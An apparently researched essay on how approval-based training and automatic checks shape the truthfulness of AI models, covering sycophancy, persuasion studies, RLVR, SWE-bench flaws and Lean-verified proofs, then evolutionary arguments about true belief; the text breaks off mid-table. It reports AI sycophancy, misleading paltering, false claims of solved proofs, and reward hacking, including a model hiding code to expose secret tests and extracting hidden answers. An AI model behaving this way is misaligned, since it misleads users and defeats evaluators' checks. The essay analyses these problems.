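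They also found more "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A language model sorted the responses into categories, and the people who checked its work hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The figures for paltering therefore deserve less weight than those for plain claims about a product.

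Satisfaction at the moment of sale is an especially bad reward, because the customer can't discover a false claim until the product arrives. A developer who collected ratings after customers had used their purchases would catch many more false claims.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. In April 2025, an OpenAI update accidentally made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

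OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a model update to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

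The episode is good evidence that the problem can occur in a widely used product, although OpenAI couldn't say how much each change contributed. It is less direct evidence about paid raters, who usually have instructions, than about ordinary users, who choose whether to rate an answer. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, but the essay *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that the company did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

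Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences increases agreement with false beliefs. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards that the reward model learns to assign. Ideal training then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number β is higher when training pushes harder towards high rewards.

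Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer agreement in 73% of comparisons. The reward for agreement is then 1 higher than the reward for correction. Let β be how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction in 73% of comparisons, training with β = 1 would have reduced agreement to 14%.

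RLHF can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the raters reward. The result also depends on how often the base model agrees. With β = 1, a model that starts at 1% would rise to only 2.7%. This example gives every agreeing response the same reward, but real rewards vary. As β grows, a few flattering responses with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

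In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop training from making the model agree more often than the base model did. In the example, this would keep agreement at 30% instead of 54%, but many false beliefs would still go uncorrected.

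Anthropic's 2026 figures come from an automatic classifier that looked for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude, its commercial assistant, for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Correct answers are hard to establish on those two subjects, so we would expect this pattern if training worked best where raters could check the answers. But Anthropic measured its own product and reported no comparison with the base model. The classifier also looked for frankness and willingness to push back, which are different from being right. For this reason, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately.

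### Does making models more persuasive make them less accurate?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change the minds of nearly 77,000 British adults about political issues. After the conversations, the researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group. They also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 factual claims the models had made, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

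Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than inaccurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models: choose the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: train on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
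| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Telling models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, but it too reduced accuracy. With this instruction, 62% of claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The model also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

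The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. People apparently responded to the amount of information, and models that produced more of it made more mistakes. In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

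This supports a limited form of the critics' worry. Rewarding persuasion can reduce accuracy even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, because the reward doesn't discourage falsehood. But the result for training on persuasive conversations shows that persuasion and accuracy don't have to conflict. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the two versions of GPT-4o, so the large drop between them can't be attributed to RLHF specifically.

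### Training for honesty

Other evidence suggests that post-training can make answers truer. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, and post-training probably taught Claude to decline the user's question about Michael Batkin. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead of approval, the models' answers became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. The reinforcement learning method was the same, so the source of the reward explains the different results.

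The before-and-after comparisons used models that companies have since replaced. Wen's team and the *Machine Bullshit* researchers trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the newest models in the persuasion study date from early 2025. Outsiders can't easily repeat such comparisons on the leading models of 2026, because companies rarely release the versions from before post-training. The experiments show that training on approval can make models less truthful, but their percentages are not estimates for current assistants.

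A developer can also reward a model for stating how confident it is. Let x be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the confidence that the model states. One suitable reward is

x − (q − x)²

The second term is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible at that accuracy. In general, a model that is right with probability c gets its highest average reward, c², by stating c. The reward therefore favors both finding better answers and stating confidence accurately.

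Scoring a model's stated confidence can teach it to judge its own reliability better, which addresses a problem Kalai and colleagues found when they only told models the penalty for errors. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is correct. If a rater accepts every correct answer but also accepts half the wrong ones, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an 80% chance of approval. The reward then teaches the model to state 80% confidence instead of 60%.

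## Do automatic tests and formal proofs close the gap?

For some tasks, a computer program can check whether an answer is correct. Andy Balaam, whose doctoral research used artificial evolution to design neural networks for simulated robots, argues in the blog post *LLMs produce plausible noise* (2026) that a model by itself produces random text that looks plausible. He credits most of what language models get right, including working code and valid proofs, to external systems that test this text and keep what is good.

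In Balaam's experiments, a list of numbers described each robot's neural network. His program changed the numbers slightly at random, measured how well the robot then behaved, and repeated this many times. The method worked only if a small change in the numbers usually caused a small change in behaviour, because the search could then improve the robots step by step. When changing a single number produced a completely different robot, nothing interesting evolved.

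Someone who builds a proof by picking random words from a dictionary has the same difficulty, because almost every change turns nonsense into different nonsense. Balaam thinks language models help by suggesting continuations that resemble what people have written, which makes good proofs and programs much easier to find. One of his examples is Deep Think, Google DeepMind's mathematics system. As he understands it, the system uses other components to choose between a model's lines of reasoning. Another example is writing Rust, a highly constrained programming language, with plenty of tests. He says chatbots without such guidance produce garbage.

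How much credit the check deserves depends on how many attempts it has to reject. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible programs of 100 tokens. Even if 10^100 of them did what the user wanted, random typing would produce one in every 10^400 attempts, far too many for any test suite to check. If half of a model's programs pass, the suite rejects only one program for each it accepts. But a model that wrote merely plausible programs would also do better than random typing. A better test of Balaam's claim is how often a model's first attempt is correct when nothing checks it afterwards.

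### Putting the check into training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the check during training, before any user sees the model. For example, a model might write eight programs for a programming problem, two of which pass the developer's test suite. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing programs score 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below. A common form of RLVR then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the passing programs more probable and those in the failing programs less probable, in proportion to these differences. The developer repeats this with many other problems. After training, the model runs with the adjusted parameters but without the test suites.

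Shapira and colleagues analysed an idealised form of training that multiplies the odds of a rewarded response by e^β. With β = 5, for example, a model that used to pass a problem's tests on 10% of first attempts would pass them on 94% after training. This applies to problems used in training, and only measurement can establish whether the model also improves on new ones.

In a footnote, Balaam grants that later training might count as a kind of external framework, but says that models trained this way still produce dangerously incorrect output, and that only external, deterministic systems can make output meet a given requirement. A reader, Silas, replied that automatic tests during training are the reason models in 2026 write good code even on the first try. He added that the models still fail often enough for a further check to help, and that they do worse where no automatic test exists.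 For example, when he asked Google's Gemini how to replace a connector on a failing room light, it suggested taping a battery light to it.

The available figures support Silas. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The tests that decide whether a model passes are hidden from it. The model can do some checking by running programs while it works, but it has to choose what to run. The trick questions about scientists that Hu and colleagues wrote allowed no outside check, and a 2026 version of Gemini still got 97.5% of them right. A model that produced only plausible noise should have scored below 50% on those questions, because the researchers designed the wrong option to be more tempting.

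First attempts fail more often when the requirements are stricter. The data company Snorkel AI (2026) gave models three trials at each task in its own programming benchmark, and in July Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.5% on a measure that also requires the code to be well written. Snorkel AI also reports how many tasks a model solves at least once and how many it solves on all three trials. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each independent trial, it will succeed at least once 94% of the time, but all three times only 22% of the time. The 94% matters for Balaam's search, where a check selects the successful attempt, while the 22% matters more to someone who uses the model without a check.

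### What passing a check guarantees

Checks differ in how much a pass establishes. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | The person found no mistake | Anything the person missed |
| A known final answer | The final answer is right | The reasoning behind it |
| A test suite | The program works in the cases it was run on | What the program does in other cases |
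| A formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended |

Many questions people ask a chat assistant, such as how to deal with a difficult colleague, allow only the first kind of check. Even where a test suite exists, it covers few of the possible cases. For example, the open-source project stdlib-js wanted a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji in half. One test checks that the function returns "hel" when given "hello" and the positions 0 and 3. The suite has 26 such tests covering ten kinds of input, but the function has to work for any text.

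### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on that function and 17 other tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts.

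METR's staff then reviewed 15 of Claude's changes. None was ready for use, though four had passed the tests. Of those four, one still lacked part of the main function, three had inadequate documentation, and all lacked enough tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed. These were rough judgements about a tiny sample, and the two projects have unusually high standards, but passing the tests clearly wasn't enough to show that a change was ready for these projects to use.

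METR (2026) followed this up in March with a larger study. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness.

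After this adjustment, about half of the models' test-passing changes would still not have been accepted. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, and a user would certainly say that these only looked right. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

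Acceptance by a maintainer is a form of human approval, and maintainers miss things. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding models that were meant to make programs faster. Of 30 such changes that maintainers had accepted, nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. Only about one in nine of the speed fixes the models proposed included a speed test. Timing a program is a better way to find out whether it has become faster than checking whether someone approved the change. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 73.5% of the changes it studied, although many of those introduced new problems that a standard code-checking tool could detect.

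### When the tests reject correct answers

The maintainers in METR's second study reviewed solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known programming benchmark. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It solves the problem if its change makes certain failing tests pass without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing those with faulty tests.

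OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty tests had remained in the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One suite required a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work beyond what the description asked for. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the suite also tested repairs to two others.

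The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones o3 kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated earlier. METR found far less of this kind of error. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable change for only one problem. The two results are compatible if most failures by ordinary models are real but most of the failures that remain for a very strong model are due to unfair tests.

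The audit also found passes that did not show skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some of the original repairs, so those repairs were evidently in their training data. These passes resemble the replies of Block's machine, which looks them up instead of working them out.

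OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Some of its tests were too strict, while others were too lenient and let incomplete repairs pass. Human reviewers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. The 80.3% first-attempt pass rate therefore has errors in both directions, which no simple adjustment can correct.

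### Passing the check without doing the task

A lenient test does more damage in training than in an exam. Suppose that, before RLVR, 8% of a model's attempts at a problem solve it, 2% pass by exploiting a gap in the tests, and 90% fail. Both kinds of pass earn the same reward, so training makes both more probable by the same factor. With β = 5, the model then solves the problem 75% of the time and exploits the gap 19% of the time. The 94% pass rate looks excellent, but one in five passes still comes from exploiting the gap. Earning a high score without doing what the check was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

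METR (2026) met a severe case in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. It hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

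| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors. It also notes that instructions and prompts can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

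Reward hacking supports part of Balaam's case, because it shows that a system trained against a check can satisfy the check instead of the user. But it fits badly with his description of models as producing noise. To extract a hidden answer, a model has to locate it and find a way to reach it, which random plausible text would hardly ever do.

Developers can make hacking harder by hiding the tests, as METR did in its 2025 study. Even so, Claude found the human developer's solution on the internet in several runs, which METR had to exclude.

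### Right answers with wrong proofs

In mathematics, the simplest check compares a model's final answer with the known one. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for instance, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing almost never works. But a model can get the right number by spotting a pattern in small cases, without showing that the pattern continues.

Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested whether models that did well on such questions could also write proofs. They gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after their release and had experts mark the full solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points. Every other model earned less than 5%, including some that rivalled the best human contestants on questions with numerical answers. The models routinely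 claimed to have solved problems that they had not. RLVR on final answers may well have encouraged this, because it rewards a correct number equally whether or not the steps before it are valid.

Proofs improved quickly after that. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model wrote solutions that, by the company's account, earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems and gave no answer to the one it could not solve. Scientific American interviewed two of its developers about why this was progress. A model that gives no answer when it has no proof is more useful than one that writes a convincing but invalid proof, even if both solve the same problems.

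By February 2026, OpenAI was testing a model on ten research problems chosen by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that, unlike competition answers, such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. An expert may need weeks to check a long proof, and any line could contain a mistake.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "m is even" means that m = a + a for some whole number a. Given m = a + a and n = b + b, a proof must supply a number c and show that m + n = c + c. The right choice is c = a + b, because the laws of addition allow (a + a) + (b + b) to be rearranged as (a + b) + (a + b).

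A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and theorems already proved. If the proof offered c = a × b, the kernel would reject it, however persuasive the explanation. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, so readers check that a proof doesn't contain it. In August 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions contained no "sorry".

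Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. Even if only one in a thousand of a model's proofs is valid, the model and Lean together form a system that lets only valid proofs through. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues recommend this combination in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* because models' unreliability otherwise limits their use in research. Balaam's account fits such a system well.

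A published list of successes doesn't show how often the first attempt worked. OpenAI said that each of its ten results cost less than $2,000 in computing, but Simon Willison remarked that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every number in a certain set is even, but mistakenly defines the set as the numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. There are no such numbers, so the claim that they are all even is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Some conventions can also mislead. For example, Lean's standard mathematics library sets 1/0 equal to 0, so a formula with division may not mean what it would in a textbook. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less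 work than reading the proof.

### Does the written proof match the checked one?

A Lean proof often comes with an ordinary proof in English, which Lean does not check, though readers may assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, although the English proof was still wrong.

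The same problem affects the most famous mathematical result that a model has produced so far. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. The company released a written proof and a Lean version. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

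Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted that the result was controversial. Much of the controversy concerned how OpenAI had announced it. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement that the company had left no time to write up the result properly or credit earlier work.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean version and found differences. At one point, the written proof limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs m + 5, so Lean has checked only a weaker result than the one in the paper. At another point, both the bound and the argument for it are different. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

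Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two separate proofs. If Hansen is right, the answer is correct, but the paper that people are trying to learn from may not explain why. In a smaller example of the same defect, Claude added 36 and 59 correctly but described a different method from the one it had used.

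Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose into Lean faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst cases, in which the prose is ambiguous, and it gives little indication of how often translations of ordinary theorems go wrong.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 groups of problems. Many came with Lean proofs. The company warned that the others might contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a representative said about half the results were published without full verification.

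Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of their release. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722, a low rate for unreviewed research. But that rate includes only the problems OpenAI itself found in a day, so the true rate could be much higher.

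Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have released the verified results first. His suggestion makes sense, because readers have no quick way to tell whether a polished but unverified manuscript is correct.

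People and Lean divided the work of checking OpenAI's next large claim. On 26 October, the company announced that a model had proved the first part of another million-dollar problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how a committee of five physicists checked that the statement in Lean matched the problem and left the computer to verify about a million lines of code. The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. The proof also has a 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" and which OpenAI had not released by then.

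## Did evolution select for true beliefs or for useful ones?

Mathematicians and physicists check proofs with brains that evolved by natural selection, which preserves traits that raise *fitness*, an organism's expected success in leaving descendants. A false belief could in principle raise fitness as much as a true one, so it is not obvious why evolved creatures should believe mostly truths.

### Darwin's doubt

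In July 1881, Charles Darwin wrote to the philosopher William Graham, whose book *The Creed of Science* he was reading. In the letter, transcribed in Epsilon's *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, Darwin said the book expressed his own "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. But he added that "the horrid doubt always arises" whether the convictions of a mind descended from the minds of lower animals are trustworthy. He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind, if it has any.

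Philosophers often quote the "horrid" doubt in Darwin's letter to Graham as a doubt about all human beliefs. Wollen (2021) argues in *Darwin's “horrid” doubt, in context* that Darwin doubted only intuitions and abstruse beliefs about metaphysics and theology. In 1860, Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that questions about God and design were too deep for the human intellect, and that a dog "might as well speculate on the mind of Newton". In his autobiography, he asked whether the human mind could be trusted when it draws "such grand conclusions" as the existence of a First Cause. The letter to Graham also supports Wollen's reading, because Darwin relies on the law of gravitation without hesitation a few lines before the doubt.

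The doubt didn't trouble Graham, who replied in *From William Graham* (1881) that he utterly failed to see why descent from animals should make a conviction less trustworthy. He could think of other arguments against intuitions, for example that people can't confirm them with each other, as they can with what they see and hear.

### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

In 1993, the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga turned Darwin's doubt into an argument against naturalism, by which he means the view that there is no God or anything like God. He has no quarrel with evolution as such, since he thinks God could have guided it. As Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, sets it out, the argument has four steps:

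1. If naturalism and current evolutionary theory are both true, the probability that our cognitive faculties are reliable is low, or else nobody can say what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to stop believing that their faculties are reliable.
3. That is also a reason to give up everything else they believe, including naturalism and evolution.
4. So nobody who follows the argument can rationally accept both.

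Plantinga calls faculties such as memory and perception reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. For the first step of his argument, he points out that selection acts on behaviour, so whether it favours true beliefs depends on how beliefs affect behaviour. He considers four possibilities. Beliefs might not cause behaviour at all. They might cause it only through their physical properties, as a singer's note can shatter a glass whatever the words mean. Their content might cause behaviour that does harm, which he thinks very unlikely. Or their content might cause behaviour that helps, as common sense supposes.

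Plantinga argues that even if common sense is right, useful behaviour doesn't require true beliefs. He imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who meets a hungry tiger. Paul might run away because he wants to pet the tiger and believes that running away is the best way to do it. Or he might think the tiger is the signal to start a race. Either mistake would save his life. To show that most of Paul's beliefs could be false at once, Plantinga supposes that Paul thinks every plant and animal is a witch. If there are no witches, Paul's belief that "that witch-tree bears apples" is false, but it will still lead him to the apples.

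Plantinga then combines the possibilities. Let R be the claim that our faculties are reliable, N naturalism, E evolutionary theory, and C the claim that the content of beliefs helps to cause behaviour. Then

P(R | N&E) = P(R | N&E&C) · P(C | N&E) + P(R | N&E&not-C) · P(not-C | N&E)

Plantinga puts the total at 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41, though he calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable. The total depends heavily on the 0.3, his probability for C. If the 0.9 and 0.2 are right, the total exceeds one half if the probability of C exceeds 43%. Plantinga sets it lower because he thinks materialists, who take a belief to be a structure in the brain, can't explain how its meaning could move a muscle when its physical properties are already enough to do so.

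Some materialists answer that, for a belief, having a certain meaning is the same thing as having certain physical properties. Plantinga replies that those properties would cause the same behaviour whether the belief was true or false, so each belief has about an even chance of being true. A creature with 1,000 independent beliefs would then have less than one chance in 10^58 of getting at least three quarters of them right. But the chance is that small only because the beliefs are treated as independent. If all 1,000 came from one faculty that was equally likely to be nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the chance would be one half.

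For the second step, Plantinga compares our faculties to a thermometer. If you learned that the factory's owner hates technology and makes some of the instruments faulty, you couldn't say how likely yours is to work, but you would stop relying on it. Scientists couldn't restore our trust in our faculties by testing them, because we would need the same faculties to read the results. Plantinga quotes Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him.

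### Would false beliefs have worked as well?

Paul's false beliefs save him from one tiger, but they also combine with his other desires. A man who thinks that running away is the way to pet an animal will also run from a puppy, and will never tame a dog. To survive for long, he would need a new false belief for every situation, chosen to produce the right movement, and whatever chose those beliefs would have to register where the tiger was.

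The witch example avoids this difficulty only because the false part of the belief doesn't affect what Paul does. He still has to keep track of which tree has apples and how to reach it. His beliefs are strictly false because he is wrong about witches, but they are accurate about everything he acts on.

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that Plantinga considers every belief system one can imagine, whereas selection acts only on the variants that actually arise. For example, zebras don't shoot lions with machine guns because no zebra ever had one, not because running away works better. Likewise, someone who says that beliefs about witches would have served our ancestors just as well has to show that a suitable system of such beliefs was available to them. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, made a related point in the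 lecture "Is Science Biologically Possible?", concluding that Darwinism gives us no reason to think either that our beliefs are mostly true or that they are mostly false.

Plantinga also relies on a remark by the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that brains evolved to get the body where it needs to be, so that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". Fitelson and Sober accept that once a set of beliefs produces useful behaviour, its truth may make no further difference to whether it evolves. But it doesn't follow that true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones. A low barometer reading is evidence that it will rain tomorrow, even though it adds nothing if you already know a storm is coming. In the same way, true beliefs could be more likely to evolve because they are more likely to produce useful behaviour.

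Beliefs and behaviour could match even if neither caused the other. In some human populations, anaemia and resistance to malaria occur together because the same gene produces both. An event in the brain could likewise produce both a belief and an action that suits it.

Law (2012) argues in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* that the content of a belief is conceptually linked to the behaviour that goes with it. Suppose a certain brain state sends an animal north whenever it is thirsty. On a view like Law's, this is part of what would make the state a belief that there is water to the north rather than to the south. Selection for animals that find water would then favour true beliefs about where it is, even if content had no causal power. Law's view of content is controversial, but it shows that Plantinga can't establish a low probability that evolved beliefs are reliable simply by assuming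 that their content doesn't affect behaviour.

Fitelson and Sober also reject the second step. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a standard pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it shouldn't conclude that the pack is faulty. Similarly, people who accept evolution and naturalism can have other grounds for thinking their faculties reliable, even if evolution made reliable faculties improbable. The third step also has a gap, because a reason to doubt that 90% of our beliefs are true isn't a reason to doubt that half are, let alone to give up all of them.

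In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) conceded an error in his separate argument that naturalism is probably false, but maintained that the argument above was unaffected. He can still say that any other grounds for trusting our faculties come from those same faculties. However, Fitelson and Sober point out that this is equally true for someone who trusts their reasoning because they believe God designed it. Neither side can justify all of its methods without relying on some of them, so this kind of doubt gives no advantage to theism.

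It is better to ask which of our faculties are reliable, and about what, than whether they are reliable overall. Fitelson and Sober think evolution might well produce minds that are good at practical matters and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. They doubt that the hypothesis of a perfect designer predicts the same uneven pattern, which includes the systematic reasoning errors that psychologists have documented.

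### Hoffman's interface theory

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, doubts the beliefs that these replies treat as safest. In his interface theory, perception is like a computer desktop. A blue icon in the corner of the screen doesn't mean that the file itself is blue or in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) add that an interface needs less information than an accurate picture, which saves time and energy.

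In his contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman writes that we should take our perceptions seriously enough to avoid cliffs and snakes, but not literally. In his view, space, time and physical objects all belong to our species' interface, which is a stronger claim than that the senses leave things out or sometimes mislead us.

His mathematical support for this is the "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a 2017 draft that Hoffman co-wrote, imagine organisms competing for territories or food. Each state of the world w has a fitness value f(w) and causes a sensation x. The competitors have the same senses, and both know how common each state of the world is. They differ only in how they choose:

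- The "Truth" organism works out which single state of the world most probably caused each sensation. It then picks the sensation whose most probable cause has the highest fitness.
- The "Fitness-only" organism averages the fitness of all the states that could have caused a sensation, weighted by their probabilities, F(x) = Σ f(w) · P(w | x). It picks the sensation with the highest average.

In the draft's numerical example there are three foods and two sensations, which we can think of as smells.

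| Food | Share of all food | Fitness value | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
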